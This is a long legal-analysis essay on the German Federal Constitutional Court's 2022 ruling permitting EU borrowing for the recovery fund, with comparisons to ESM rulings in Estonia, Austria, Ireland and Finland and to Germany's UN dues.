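The ESM depends on capital that each member has promised up to a fixed amount. During the pandemic the EU instead borrowed in its own name, and the member states will repay much of the debt through their contributions to the EU budget, some of it as late as 2058. Germany gave no guarantee and subscribed no capital, so the lenders had claims only against the EU. The Federal Constitutional Court allowed this borrowing by six votes to one in *Act Ratifying the EU Own Resources Decision* (6 December 2022), although it had doubts about much of the legal basis.

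### A debt repaid through the EU budget

The EU gets most of its revenue from "own resources", which are customs duties and payments that member states calculate from their VAT receipts, unrecycled plastic packaging and gross national income (GNI). An own resources decision fixes the categories and the maximum amount. All the governments must agree to it, and each state must then approve it under its own constitution, which in Germany requires a statute.

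The decision of 14 December 2020 allowed the European Commission to borrow up to 750 billion euros in 2018 prices for the Next Generation EU recovery fund. Up to 360 billion was for loans that member states have to repay. The other 390 billion was for spending, mostly grants. Recipients don't repay grants, so this part of the debt is repaid from the EU budget. Germany contributes about 24% of that budget, so its share of the 390 billion is roughly 94 billion before interest.

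Lenders also wanted assurance that the EU would always have enough revenue to repay them. The EU may normally collect up to 1.40% of its members' combined GNI in a year. The decision raised that limit by 0.6 percentage points, solely to cover the recovery debt and only until the EU has paid it off.

The Bundestag passed the German act of approval on 25 March 2021. The next day the Court barred the Federal President from signing it, which held up the whole fund because every member state had to approve the EU's borrowing decision. On 15 April the judges let the act proceed. After a summary review, they did not think it highly likely that the borrowing violated parliament's budget rights, and they concluded that stopping the fund would clearly do more harm than letting it start. The EU made the first payments in late June.

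One of the two remaining complaints came from a group of almost 2,300 citizens led by Bernd Lucke, an economist who had co-founded Alternative for Germany and left it in 2015. The other came from a single complainant. The federal government and the Bundestag argued that both were inadmissible because parliament had transferred no new powers to the EU. The judges disagreed. They held that parliament cannot use an ordinary statute to approve an EU measure that goes beyond the treaties, and that the right to vote would mean little if citizens could not challenge such a statute.

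The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Organklage der AfD-Bundestagsfraktion im Zusammenhang mit dem Eigenmittelbeschluss-Ratifizierungsgesetz* (2023), an order issued that October, dismissed a suit that Alternative for Germany's parliamentary group had brought over the same act, because the group had not shown that it was entitled to sue.

### From a shortfall to a bill for Germany

In normal years Germany just pays its contribution. It could have to pay more for the recovery debt in the following way:

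1. The EU budget does not contain enough money for the interest and repayments due.
2. The Commission tries to close the gap by managing its cash and, if necessary, borrowing for a short time.
3. If that fails, the Commission asks all members for cash in proportion to their expected contributions.
4. If a member fails to pay, the Commission may ask the others to cover the missing part, again in proportion.
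5. The member that failed to pay still owes its part, and the EU must compensate those that stepped in.

Suppose the Commission needs 10 billion euros. Germany's normal share is 2.4 billion. If states that provide 30% of the contributions fail to pay, Germany must provide 24/70 of the total, or about 3.4 billion, and the extra 1 billion counts as an advance. If every other state fails to pay, the Commission can ask Germany for all 10 billion.

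However, in any one year the Commission can call from a member no more than that member's share of the extra 0.6 percentage points. For Germany, this is 0.6% of its GNI of about 3.6 trillion euros, or close to 21.8 billion euros, which is the federal government's estimate of the worst case. Even if the Commission needed 40 billion and only Germany could pay, it could not call more than this from Germany that year.

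The ESM treaty also lets solvent members cover other members' shares, but Germany's ceiling caps the total it will ever pay in, whereas the limit on the recovery debt resets each year.

### What the worst case would cost

At the hearing in July 2022 the judges questioned three economists, Lars Feld, Gabriel Felbermayr and Clemens Fuest, about Germany's exposure. The Federal Constitutional Court recorded these estimates:

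| Situation | Source of the estimate | Cost to Germany per year, in billion euros |
|---|---|---|
| The EU repays at the pace the government expects | Federal government | 3.84, without interest |
| The EU repays at the fastest permitted pace | Federal government | About 7 |
| Every other member defaults on the extra calls | Second complainant | 20.81 |
| The same | Federal government, and Feld using finance ministry data | 21.8 |
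| The same | Felbermayr | 25.4 |
| The same | Fuest | 28 |
| The same | Lucke's group | 24.84 to 32.25 |

The EU may repay at most 7.5% of the 390 billion in a year, or 29.25 billion. Germany would provide 24% of that, which gives the figure of about 7 billion. The default scenarios would add to this regular share, but all three economists called those scenarios highly unrealistic.

The worst-case estimates are fairly close, so the dispute was mostly about what to compare them with. Feld calculated that 21.8 billion a year would add up to 675.8 billion by 2058. Lucke's group put the total risk at about 770 billion. The judges decided that only the yearly figure counted, because parliament adopts a new budget each year.

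Measuring the recovery debt by its yearly amount is convenient for anyone defending the fund. In the earlier cases the judges had looked at totals, 170 billion euros for the first rescue measures and 190 billion for the ESM. There is a good reason for the difference, since Germany might have had to pay most of its ESM capital within a short time, while the recovery debt can never produce a bill larger than the yearly limit. But the yearly test gives little weight to duration. It treats a commitment of 20 billion euros a year for three years the same as one for thirty. The judges acknowledged that the Bundestag of 2021 had bound its successors for decades, but considered such commitments a normal part of lawmaking.

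The judges then compared the worst case, 21 to 28 billion euros, with federal budgets of 357 billion in 2019 and a planned 424 billion in 2024. It equals 5% to 7% of the 2024 budget. But Germany's Federal Court of Audit told the judges that existing commitments had practically paralysed the budget and left only about 10% of it freely available. If so, the worst case would take up between half and two thirds of the money parliament was still free to allocate.

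Even this burden would probably not amount to a violation under the Court's test, which requires that budget autonomy effectively fail for an appreciable period. Much of the budget is tied up by statutes that the Bundestag can change, even if changing them is slow and unpopular. The judges concluded that the burden would restrict parliament considerably but would not leave it without meaningful budget power. As in the earlier cases, they left open whether the principle of democracy sets an enforceable upper limit.

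### Why budget autonomy survived

The complainants also relied on the 2011 rule against permanent liability for other states' decisions. The judges answered that the fund was temporary and had a fixed size and purpose. They also did not regard the extra calls as liability for other states, because a solvent member only advances the money and the defaulting member still owes it.

This second answer works well for a state that pays three months late, but less well for an insolvent one. The EU would have to compensate Germany from a budget that the members finance, so if nearly all the others had stopped paying, Germany could hardly expect its money back soon. The judges did not need to solve this problem, because they saw almost no chance that Germany would be left alone with the debt. They added that a small probability should carry more weight when the possible loss is larger.

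Parliament's influence over the spending was harder to defend. The Bundestag votes on every ESM loan but did not vote on each country's recovery plan. It approved the borrowing as a whole in 2021, and afterwards could only question the government and try to influence how Germany voted in Brussels. The Federal Constitutional Court held that its requirements for the EFSF and the ESM were "not directly applicable" to the EU's system of own resources. In that system the Bundestag approves the revenue and supervises the government, while the European Parliament helps decide the spending.

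The recovery money did not go through the European Parliament's normal budget procedure. The judges therefore said its democratic foundation was weak at best and the Bundestag had to make up for this. The Bundestag has a continuing duty to monitor how the EU uses the money and how the risks develop. If new information casts doubt on the original forecast, it must act at once to protect the federal budget. This is a much weaker safeguard than a vote on each payment, because the EU may have spent the money by the time the Bundestag notices a problem.

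The Court had imposed a similar duty on 21 June 2016, when it ruled on the European Central Bank's 2012 plan to buy the bonds of states in a rescue programme. Losses on those bonds could have reached the federal budget through the Bundesbank, for example by reducing the profit it pays to the government. The judges held that the plan posed no constitutionally relevant threat to the Bundestag's budget rights if the central bank kept to the limits that the EU's Court of Justice had set in 2015. But they required the government and the Bundestag to monitor any purchases for a concrete danger to the budget, considering both the volume and the risk of the bonds. The central bank never carried out the plan.

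In 2022 the judges also considered all of Germany's euro-related commitments together and found that the Bundestag still controlled its own decisions. The Court of Audit had warned that nobody could reliably assess the combined risk, but such uncertainty helps parliament because the judges defer to parliament's forecasts.

### The conditions for EU borrowing

Most of the judgment is about whether the EU may borrow like this at all. Under Article 311 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU finances its budget wholly from own resources, "without prejudice to other revenue". Before the pandemic this other revenue, such as fines and taxes on EU staff, made up only about 1% of the budget. The judges found no specific power to borrow in the treaties. They accepted that borrowed money might count as other revenue in exceptional circumstances, if it met at least these conditions:

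| Condition | How the recovery fund met it | Where doubts remained |
|---|---|---|
| The own resources decision authorises the borrowing | The decision of 2020 did so expressly | The judges had no objection |
| The EU uses the money only for a specified purpose within its powers | Dealing with the consequences of the pandemic | At least 37% was for climate goals and 20% for digital ones; 77.5 billion euros went to existing EU programmes |
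| The borrowing is limited in time and amount | 750 billion euros in 2018 prices; no new net borrowing after 2026; full repayment by the end of 2058 | The EU could start another programme later |
| The borrowed money does not exceed own resources | 750 billion against a regular budget of 1,074 billion for 2021 to 2027 | The planned amounts for 2021 and 2022 were each about double that year's regular budget |

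The first condition protects the Bundestag most directly. An own resources decision cannot take effect without a German statute, so the EU cannot enlarge or extend the recovery debt unless the Bundestag votes again. The judges also ruled out borrowing to finance the EU's general budget. Such borrowing would require a treaty amendment, and a unanimous decision by the governments would not be enough.

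The second condition caused more difficulty. The EU had relied on Article 122, which allows it to respond to economic emergencies and to help states hit by exceptional events. Lucke's group argued that the fund was really a general stimulus package, and much of the evidence supported this. Under its main programme, the EU distributed only 30% of the grant money according to how far economies had shrunk in 2020 and 2021. It distributed the rest according to population, earlier income levels and unemployment, and it planned payments until 2026, long after the first shock.

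The group also said that the fund broke the bailout prohibition. The judges found no direct breach, because the EU had taken on new debt of its own rather than assuming anyone else's. They could not rule out an indirect breach, because a heavily indebted state that receives a grant needs to borrow less, so investors put less pressure on it to keep its finances in order.

The complaint by Lucke's group failed because the Court intervenes only if the EU has manifestly exceeded its powers in a way that shifts the balance between it and the member states. The judges shared many of the group's doubts about the EU's interpretation but found it tenable. For instance, they accepted comparing the size of the debt with the seven-year budget, even though the EU normally budgets by the year.

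### Müller's dissent

In his dissent, Peter Müller argued that the majority had avoided its task by listing serious doubts about the EU's powers without deciding whether any of them was justified. He opened with a line from Bertolt Brecht, "To see the curtain down and nothing settled", and said that leaving the matter unsettled was a poor way to protect the right to democracy. He argued that the court's own case law required it to interpret the treaties thoroughly before saying whether a breach was manifest.

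Müller would at least have referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice. The majority saw no need, since it had no reason to expect a narrower interpretation from that court than its own. Müller replied that the Court of Justice had never ruled on the question, and that the majority had not settled on an interpretation to compare with that court's answer. This is a strong objection. A referral would have delayed the judgment but need not have interrupted the fund, because the EU was already paying out the money.

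Müller also doubted that the conditions would restrain borrowing. The treaties give the EU many tasks, and on the majority's reasoning each of them might justify new debt. A time limit on one programme does not stop the EU from starting another. Borrowing came to about 40% of the EU's regular and recovery spending combined, which he considered a second pillar of EU finance rather than an exception. He expected the EU to keep the temporary instrument in some form, as it had kept others after earlier crises.

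The government had given him some support for this. The Federal Constitutional Court's press release on the judgment, *Constitutional complaints challenging the Act Ratifying the EU Own Resources Decision* (2022), reports his point that the finance minister had told the Bundestag the fund was a necessary step towards a fiscal union. In court, the government and the Bundestag described the fund as a one-time response to an unprecedented crisis, and the majority relied on that description.

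The majority's best reply to Müller is that another programme of this kind would again need unanimous agreement among EU governments and a German statute. This is a serious answer on the Bundestag's control of the budget, because a parliament that must consent to each round of debt has not lost control of the budget. It is a weaker answer to Müller's main objection, that the EU had acquired a power without a treaty amendment, because the majority itself had said that governments cannot change the EU's financial system just by agreeing unanimously. His dissent does not argue that Germany could not afford the debt.

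### Borrowing for Ukraine and for defence

The claim that the recovery fund was unique soon became harder to defend. *EU Foreign Policy via Enhanced Cooperation*, an analysis for the Swedish institute SIEPS, explains that 24 of the EU's leaders agreed on 18 December 2025 that the EU would borrow 90 billion euros to lend to Ukraine for 2026 and 2027. Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia do not share the cost. Hungary blocked a necessary change to the EU's long-term budget in February 2026 but dropped its veto on 22 April.

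Ukraine pays no interest on the EU's €90bn loan and has to repay it only once Russia has paid reparations. Thomadakis (2026) argued in *The EU's €90bn Ukraine loan solves liquidity, not liability* that the EU had secured the cash Ukraine needed but had not settled who would ultimately pay.

Lucke, a former complainant, argued against joint borrowing again, this time writing with the economist Dirk Meyer. Meyer and Lucke expect that Russia will not pay, so they treat the loan as a grant that will cost Germany about 21.6 billion euros plus interest. They object mainly that the Bundestag had no direct vote. The EU needed only the agreement of all the governments and the European Parliament to use its long-term budget to cover the loan, although repayment may later fall on national budgets. They think this conflicts with the rule, which the Court repeated in 2022, that the Bundestag must approve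 each large aid measure individually.

The federal government (Bundesregierung) defended the loan in *90-Milliarden-Ukraine-Paket der EU* (2026), its June answer to questions from Alternative for Germany's group in the Bundestag. It said that the EU had used Article 212, which covers financial cooperation with countries outside the EU, rather than the emergency clause, and that borrowing for such loans was an established practice. The headroom in the EU budget, which is the gap between the maximum the EU may collect and the maximum it plans to spend, backs the borrowing. In 2021 the Bundestag approved the maximum the EU may collect, so the government considers any cost to Germany covered by that vote. With three countries staying out, it put Germany's share at about 25%, which would be 22.5 billion euros if Ukraine repaid nothing.

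In 2021 the Bundestag approved a ceiling on EU revenue in general, four years before anyone proposed this loan. The additional 0.6 percentage points cannot cover the loan because the EU may use them only for the recovery debt. The yearly limit on what a single member must advance also applies only to that debt. The 2021 vote would probably be enough if the Court regarded the loan as ordinary EU budget business, but the Court might expect more from the Bundestag if it saw the loan as a new special-purpose debt like the recovery fund.

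Before the EU adopted the package, the constitutional lawyer Hanno Kube saw good reasons for authorising the borrowing in the own resources decision, as he wrote in Verfassungsblog's *Kreditaufnahme statt Konfiskation* (2026). This stricter approach would have required a German statute. The EU authorised the borrowing in an ordinary regulation instead.

Much depends on whether the EU's money for Ukraine is really a loan. In 2022 the judges described the EU's earlier borrowing as limited in amount and used only to make loans, and they did not object to it. The recovery fund differed from that borrowing because it included grants. The money for Ukraine is formally a loan and fits the judges' description. Economically it resembles a grant if repayment depends on reparations that may never come, though the EU has also reserved the right to use frozen Russian assets.

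The EU's defence programme SAFE, adopted in May 2025, provides up to 150 billion euros in loans. Meyer and Lucke criticise the EU for basing it on the emergency clause, which it also used for the recovery fund. SAFE should cost Germany less than grants would, because the borrowers are supposed to repay. But in 2022 the judges accepted the use of the clause only for a historically exceptional case. A long-term effort to rearm is harder to describe that way than a pandemic, even if the war that prompted it was an emergency.

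Meyer and Lucke thought in March 2026 that constitutional complaints against the Ukraine loan were possible. The Court does not appear to have ruled on that loan or on SAFE, and new complainants would have to meet a stricter requirement than Lucke's group did in 2021. In November, Bentzien's *BVerfG verwirft Verfahren gegen PEPP-Programm der EZB* (2026) reported that the judges had dismissed two cases against the European Central Bank's pandemic bond purchases. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Inadmissible challenges to the Pandemic Emergency Purchase Programme (PEPP)* (2026) states that anyone who claims that the EU has exceeded its powers must now engage with the reasoned position of the government and the Bundestag, if they have examined the question in substance. Complainants against the Ukraine loan would therefore have to answer the government's arguments on Article 212. The order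 dealt with claims about the EU's powers, so it is less clear whether the requirement also applies to a voter who argues only that the Bundestag has lost control of its budget.

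## How other countries' courts judged the ESM

Seventeen countries had to approve the same ESM treaty, so other courts' judgments on it help show whether the German limits are specific to Germany. The highest courts of Estonia, Austria and Ireland heard challenges, and all three let their countries join. The Estonian and Austrian judges relied on the ceiling, as the German judges did, but none of the three courts required its own country to have a veto.

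### Estonia's emergency vote

Estonia held 0.1860% of the ESM's shares. It can normally block a loan, but under the emergency procedure, which requires an 85% majority, only Germany, France and Italy can do so alone. The version of the treaty finance ministers signed in July 2011 required unanimity even in emergencies.

In March 2012 Indrek Teder, Estonia's Chancellor of Justice, asked the country's Supreme Court to declare this procedure unconstitutional. The chancellor reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, so Teder could sue without claiming a violation of his own rights. According to the Supreme Court of Estonia's *Constitutional judgment 3-4-1-6-12* (2012), he pointed out that Estonia's subscription of 1.302 billion euros equalled about 8.5% of its GDP, while its contribution to the IMF was about 0.7%. Germany's 190 billion euros came to roughly 7% of German GDP, so Estonia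 was promising somewhat more relative to its economy.

Teder's view of budget autonomy was close to the German one. He argued that the Riigikogu, the Estonian parliament, may not take on obligations so large that later parliaments could no longer make real choices about spending. He thought that for a commitment of this size, the Riigikogu had to have influence over the terms of each loan as well as approve the treaty, and it could have that influence only if Estonia's vote counted. He doubted that the emergency procedure would even save time, since Germany would still have to ask the Bundestag first.

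All 19 justices of Estonia's Supreme Court decided the case on 12 July 2012, two days after the German hearing on the ESM. The majority began by reading the treaty as capping Estonia's payments at 1.302 billion euros, even if other members default. Two months later, the German judges demanded a declaration that Germany's payments were capped in the same way.

The majority agreed with Teder that the procedure interfered with parliament's budget powers. Other members could grant a loan against Estonia's vote, and if the loan was not repaid, Estonia might have to pay up to 1.153 billion euros of callable capital. The Riigikogu could instruct its minister how to vote, but this might not change the outcome. It also could not cancel the obligation later, although it could cancel domestic spending.

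The justices then asked whether the interference was proportionate, meaning suitable for a legitimate purpose, necessary for it and reasonable given how serious the interference was. The purpose was to protect the euro area when its members could not agree. The majority linked this purpose to Estonia's own constitution, reasoning that a state needs a stable economy to pay for the rights it guarantees.

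The majority found the 85% threshold necessary. Estonia would have had a veto only if the threshold were above 99.814% of the votes, which in practice means unanimity. Raising it to 90% or 95% would not have been enough, and requiring unanimity would have let a single small member block an urgent loan.

The majority also considered the interference mild, for several reasons. The European Commission and the European Central Bank must both find that there is an emergency. Borrowers receive the money in instalments, so the ESM can stop paying if they ignore its conditions. Parliaments can read the ESM's accounts, so a capital call should not come as a complete surprise. Estonia might also need help one day.

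The majority also said, less convincingly, that a veto would not have helped the Riigikogu predict whether a borrower would repay. This is true, but Teder wanted the veto so that Estonians could decide for themselves whether to take the risk, however hard it was to assess.

### Ten votes to nine

Nine of the 19 justices would have upheld Teder's challenge. Six of them wrote together that the court had rushed the most important constitutional case in its history. They argued that the court should have demanded a proper risk analysis from the government, and that the Riigikogu would have no real options once the treaty bound it. They also calculated that the six largest members held 86.5% of the votes, so the other eleven, including Estonia, Austria, Ireland and Finland, could not stop an emergency loan even if they all voted against it.

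Another dissenter, Tambet Tampuu, thought proportionality was the wrong test. Courts use it to decide how far the state may restrict a person's rights, but this case was about whether parliament may give away part of its budget power. In his view, only the people could allow that, by changing the constitution in a referendum. ERR News' *MPs Suggest Referendum for ESM* reported that five members of parliament also called for a referendum on the treaty.

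Jaak Luik went further and read the constitution's promise that Estonian sovereignty is "timeless and inalienable" as an absolute ban on restricting it. The majority answered that Estonia had already concluded more than a thousand international agreements, each restricting its freedom to some extent. Luik also found it unjust that one of the poorest euro countries should guarantee the stability of much richer ones. Carri Ginter, who had spoken for the University of Tartu's law faculty at the hearing, opened his case note, *Constitutionality of the European Stability Mechanism in Estonia*, with Luik's complaint about a "rushed judgment" (Ginter, 2013).

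Because the vote was narrow, the judgment is weaker evidence that small states can accept being outvoted. If one more judge had dissented, the court would have held the emergency procedure unconstitutional, and Estonia could not have joined without a change to the treaty or its own constitution.

Even the majority of the Supreme Court of Estonia wanted more from parliament than a single vote on the treaty. It warned that it might be unconstitutional if only the EU affairs committee could instruct the minister on an emergency loan and the full Riigikogu could not take over the matter. This resembles the German judgment of February 2012 against the panel of nine, but the Estonian justices were less strict because they allowed a committee to act for parliament as long as the full chamber could still step in.

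### Austria and the declaration of 2012

The Austrian case came from Carinthia, a southern province. According to the European University Institute, its governor belonged to the FPK, a party that had split from the late Jörg Haider's political movement. The provincial government objected to Austria's subscription of almost 19.5 billion euros and argued that Austria might have to pay more if other members defaulted.

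In *SV 2/12-18* (16 March 2013), the Austrian Constitutional Court rejected every part of the challenge. On the extra payments, the judges simply referred to the members' joint declaration of September 2012. Austria had ratified the treaty in July 2012, before the German ruling, so it benefited from a safeguard it had not demanded.

The Carinthian government complained that the Austrian parliament had never approved this declaration. The judges replied that parliament did not have to, because the declaration only confirmed one possible meaning of a text it had already approved. Under their reasoning, a declaration that gave the treaty a new meaning would have required parliament's consent. Governments therefore cannot rely on a declaration alone to add a ceiling that a treaty's text lacks.

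The Austrian judges also conceded that the treaty, read alone, could be taken to mean that the ceiling did not apply to extra calls after a default. Villu Kõve, an Estonian justice who voted with the majority, was unconvinced that his country's payments were capped at 1.302 billion euros. Since judges in two other countries saw the ambiguity that Wendel had dismissed, asking for the declaration was probably sensible.

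Austria's parliament added articles to the constitution that require its approval for each ESM loan, but it cannot veto capital calls that cover losses or prevent a default. The Austrian Constitutional Court held that the constitution does not require parliament to approve every act of an international body. Like the German judges, the court relied on parliament's vote on each loan.

The Austrian judges held that the obligations were defined and limited. They would not consider whether joining was wise, because the choice between the ESM and its alternatives was political. Unlike the German judges, they did not ask whether parliament would still have meaningful power over the budget if Austria had to pay the full amount.

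### What the two Pringle rulings settled

In Ireland, Thomas Pringle, an independent member of parliament, argued that the treaty took away part of the country's sovereignty and therefore needed a referendum. The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear ESM appeal on Monday* reported that the High Court found no unconstitutional loss of budgetary sovereignty and noted that the Dáil, the lower house, had to approve Ireland's maximum liability of 11.14 billion euros.

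Under an Irish precedent of 1987, a government may not give away its power to conduct foreign policy unless the people agree in a referendum. The appeal depended on whether the ESM treaty gave away that power, and in *Pringle v Government of Ireland and Others* (2012) the Supreme Court of Ireland held by six votes to one that it did not. Other members could outvote Ireland on some decisions, but the majority thought those decisions only carried out a policy that Ireland had accepted by joining.

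The distinction between setting a policy and carrying it out is useful but difficult to apply. If a treaty fixes a fund's capital and limits its lending to euro states in financial trouble, a majority vote on one loan looks like carrying out the policy. If the members can vote to give the fund a new task, they are setting policy. A loan of tens of billions of euros on contested terms is harder to classify. The classification depends largely on how precisely the treaty describes the fund's purpose, a test similar to the German rule against imprecise authorisations.

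The Irish judges asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the ESM broke the bailout prohibition. The full court held in *Thomas Pringle v Government of Ireland* on 27 November 2012 that it did not. It reasoned that a borrower remains responsible to its own creditors and owes the ESM a new debt, and that strict conditions must encourage the borrower to put its finances in order. The court also held that members who cover a defaulting member's capital call do not become guarantors of its debt, because the defaulting member still has to pay.

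The court ruled on EU law and did not decide how much control a national parliament must keep over its budget. But its ruling shows that lending to another state is legally different from assuming its debts, even when the financial risk is much the same. The German judges used a similar distinction in 2022, when they treated extra payments for the EU's recovery debt as advances.

### Finland's committee

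Finland has no constitutional court. The Constitutional Law Committee, which is made up of members of parliament, reviews bills and treaties before parliament approves them, and the other institutions generally treat its opinions as authoritative. If the committee finds a conflict with the constitution, parliament can usually still approve the bill or treaty with a two-thirds majority.

The committee examined the ESM treaty three times, twice as a draft in 2011 and finally in 2012. It was concerned that Finland's liabilities might increase without parliament's consent, and its objections led to a change in the draft. Lunardelli (2014) reports that the committee found the euro-crisis measures largely compatible with the constitution.

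The Finnish committee had an advantage over the courts because it could influence the treaty while ministers were still negotiating it. When the German judges ruled, the text was final and the governments could only add a declaration. The committee's weakness is that its members belong to government and opposition parties, so they may be tempted to see constitutional problems in policies they dislike and overlook them in policies they support.

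Finland's three governing parties later disagreed over whether planned changes to the ESM would breach the country's budgetary sovereignty, according to Leiden Law Blog's *Finnish Constitutional Law Committee adopts ultra vires review of secondary*. *Who is ultra vires now?* (Leino-Sandberg, 2020) reports that in June 2020 Finland's Constitutional Law Committee adopted a highly critical statement on the EU's proposed recovery fund. Concern for parliament's control of the budget therefore exists outside Germany, even in a country without a constitutional court.

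### Where the countries agree and differ

| | Ceiling | Parliament's consent | Veto | Size relative to the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Required, and secured under international law | To the treaty and each loan | Required for the ESM | No fixed share; budget autonomy must survive |
| Estonia | The majority relied on it | To the treaty; the full chamber should be able to instruct the minister | Not required in an emergency | A large sum alone is not a serious interference |
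| Austria | The judges relied on it | To the treaty and each loan, but not every capital call | Not required for capital calls | A political question |
| Ireland | The High Court noted a fixed liability | To the liability; no referendum | Not required for carrying out agreed policy | Not decisive |
| Finland | The committee objected to increases without consent | To the treaty and to higher liabilities | No general requirement known | No fixed share known |

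The ceiling and parliament's consent to it have the broadest support. The ceiling made the ESM treaty's other clauses much easier for the judges to accept, but these judgments do not establish that every treaty needs one, since this treaty already had a ceiling they could rely on. No court set a maximum share of GDP, even though Teder had given the Estonian justices the figure of 8.5%.

Germany differs in the veto and in the consequences of failing the test. In Estonia and Ireland, the people can approve a transfer of power by referendum, and in Finland a two-thirds majority is usually enough. Germany's eternity clause rules out any such approval.

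Germany could also demand a veto because its share was so large. If Estonia's court had demanded the same, the emergency procedure would have required unanimity. The German condition could work only because smaller members did not insist on it too. This supports the critics who want the Court to consider how its rules would work for other democracies.

If 17 states set up a fund in which each has one vote and decisions need 80% of the votes, 14 votes are enough and no state can block a decision alone. Germany could then be outvoted, as Estonia could be in an ESM emergency. The German rulings do not clearly forbid this, because they require a say over a fund's spending only when the commitment is large enough to endanger budget autonomy.

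Germany could therefore probably join such a fund if its payments were capped at an amount the federal budget could easily absorb. If its liability were as large as in the ESM, the Estonian majority's reasoning might still allow membership, but the German judges would probably want a veto or some other strong influence.

A treaty with neither a veto nor a ceiling would be harder to defend, although Kõve did not rule one out in his separate opinion. He wrote that a state need not know the exact amount of its obligations under every treaty, as long as they could not endanger its sovereignty or its duties to its residents.

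## Whether the rules cover ordinary membership dues

Kõve's remark fits most of the international organisations Germany belongs to. They charge assessed contributions, usually under a treaty that sets no maximum, and few have any link to the EU. The Court has never ruled on such dues, so one has to infer from the rescue-fund cases whether its budget rules cover them and, if so, what those rules would require.

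### Treaties without a link to the EU

The wording of the 2011 ruling supports reading the rules broadly. The Federal Constitutional Court barred Germany from permanent mechanisms under "international treaties" that amount to liability for other states' decisions, and it required the Bundestag to approve large aid measures at the "international or European Union level". In describing how Germany binds itself financially abroad, the court also listed international cooperation and systems of collective security, which include the UN, alongside European integration.

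The origin of the rules is a better argument for applying them outside the EU than their wording. The Federal Constitutional Court derived them from the principle of democracy, which the eternity clause puts beyond amendment. An act of approval is an ordinary statute, so it cannot permit what even a constitutional amendment cannot. The Bundestag would lose as much by handing its budget to a world organisation as by handing it to a European fund. In 2014 the court also traced its ban on blanket authorisations to a 1981 decision about Eurocontrol, an air traffic agency outside the EU. But that decision concerned public powers that Germany had given the agency, not payments from the budget.

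The narrow reading relies mostly on the 2011 rule about who may sue, which lets voters challenge treaty commitments with an institutional connection to the EU. The judges added that even a substantial international commitment need not infringe the Bundestag's budget rights. In 2014 they accepted that parliament may in general leave essential budget decisions to an international organisation, and they gave parliament a margin of appreciation over possible losses whenever Germany joins an international financial institution. Judges this lenient about an institution that might lose billions would hardly be stricter about one that charges its members for staff and offices.

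Both readings may be partly right, since who may sue is a separate question from what the Basic Law requires. The judges wrote only that voters' right to sue exists "at all events" for commitments linked to the EU, which leaves other treaties undecided. The court might not hear a voter's challenge to Germany's UN dues, but a parliamentary group or a quarter of the Bundestag's members could still bring a case. The rules therefore probably bind every act of approval, although voters may be unable to enforce them for commitments not linked to the EU.

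The most important rule for membership dues is the ban on incalculable burdens to which parliament has not consented, because other states help decide how much Germany owes. Some of the other rules do not suit dues. A yearly contribution does not normally cover another state's debts. It is also not aid given in solidarity, so the Bundestag need not vote on each project that an organisation pays for.

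### How the UN works out Germany's bill

Under Article 17 of the UN Charter, reproduced in the United Nations' *About Finance and Budget*, the General Assembly approves the budget and divides the cost among the members. It adopts a budget every year, and every three years it separately adopts a scale of percentages based on each country's capacity to pay.

The poorest members pay 0.001% of the UN's regular budget and the United States pays 22%, the maximum. The UN General Assembly's *Barème des quotes-parts pour la répartition des dépenses* sets Germany's rate for 2025 to 2027 at 5.692%, which is about 196 million dollars of the 3.45 billion dollar budget for 2026. Germany's actual bill was lower because the UN deducts credits from what each member owes. The UN Committee on Contributions' *Contributions received for 2026 for the United Nations Regular Budget* (2026) lists the bill as 182,227,359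 dollars and records that Germany paid on 3 February, five days before the deadline.

Peacekeeping has its own budgets and a modified scale. Poorer countries get discounts of up to 90%, and the five permanent members of the Security Council make up the difference, so this relief costs Germany nothing. Rich countries outside the permanent five normally pay their regular rate. At that rate, Germany would pay about 290 million of the 5.1 billion dollars budgeted for the year from July 2026, bringing its regular and peacekeeping dues to roughly 470 million dollars a year.

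Germany cannot block either budget. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues*, the Assembly usually adopts the regular budget by consensus. If it votes, the budget needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and each country has one vote. When all 193 members vote, 129 can adopt a budget that binds the rest. The United States, China, Japan and Germany pay about 55% of the regular budget but have four of the 193 votes.

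Paying a large contribution gives a state little power over the Assembly's budget decisions, as a vote in June 2026 showed. The United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis* (2026) reports that the Assembly's budget committee approved 446.4 million dollars for the UN force in Lebanon by 139 votes to 4. The United States, whose share is about 117 million dollars at its peacekeeping rate of 26.15%, voted against. It objected to paragraphs about an unpaid Israeli debt rather than to the total, but it would have been outvoted on the total just as easily. Germany's share is about 25 million dollars.

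Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state loses its vote in the General Assembly only when its arrears equal or exceed its dues for the previous two full years, and the Assembly can make an exception if the state failed to pay for reasons beyond its control. An ESM member, by contrast, loses its votes as soon as it misses a payment. The United States came close to the UN limit in 2026 and then paid $725 million in September. RYT9's *สหรัฐยอมจ่าย 725 ล้านดอลล์ให้ UN หวังรักษาสิทธิออกเสียงใน UNGA* (2026) quotes a UN spokesman as saying that the country was no longer at risk of losing its vote in 2027, although it still owed $1.312 billion to the regular budget.

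### The entry in the federal budget

The duty to pay comes from the treaty, which the Bundestag approved by statute in 1973, before Germany joined. The money comes from the Federal Foreign Office's section of the yearly budget. Because the dues are foreseeable, parliament has to budget for them using a realistic forecast.

Dues are much easier to forecast than a call for ESM capital, but the amount is still an estimate when the Bundestag adopts its budget, normally in late autumn, because the UN often settles its own budget only in the last days of December. The bill is also in dollars, so its cost in euros depends on the exchange rate. Germany's 182 million dollars comes to about 152 million euros at 1.20 dollars to the euro and about 166 million at 1.10.

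If the estimate is too low, the government can submit a supplementary budget. For a sudden increase, the finance minister's emergency power may be more useful than it would be for an ESM capital call, because parliament knows the legal basis of UN dues in advance but not their maximum amount. If the Security Council creates a new peacekeeping mission mid-year, Germany's share is probably both unforeseen and unavoidable. The Federal Budget Code also does not require a supplementary budget when the extra spending meets a legal obligation.

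The Bundestag has little real choice about these entries, since Germany would breach the Charter by leaving them out. This resembles the situation the judges warned of, in which parliament merely carries out what others have decided. The Bundestag has to exert its influence earlier, by shaping the government's position in the UN negotiations. If Wendel is right that parliament's right to information extends beyond EU matters, the government must tell it enough about a planned increase for it to judge the consequences.

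### When other members do not pay

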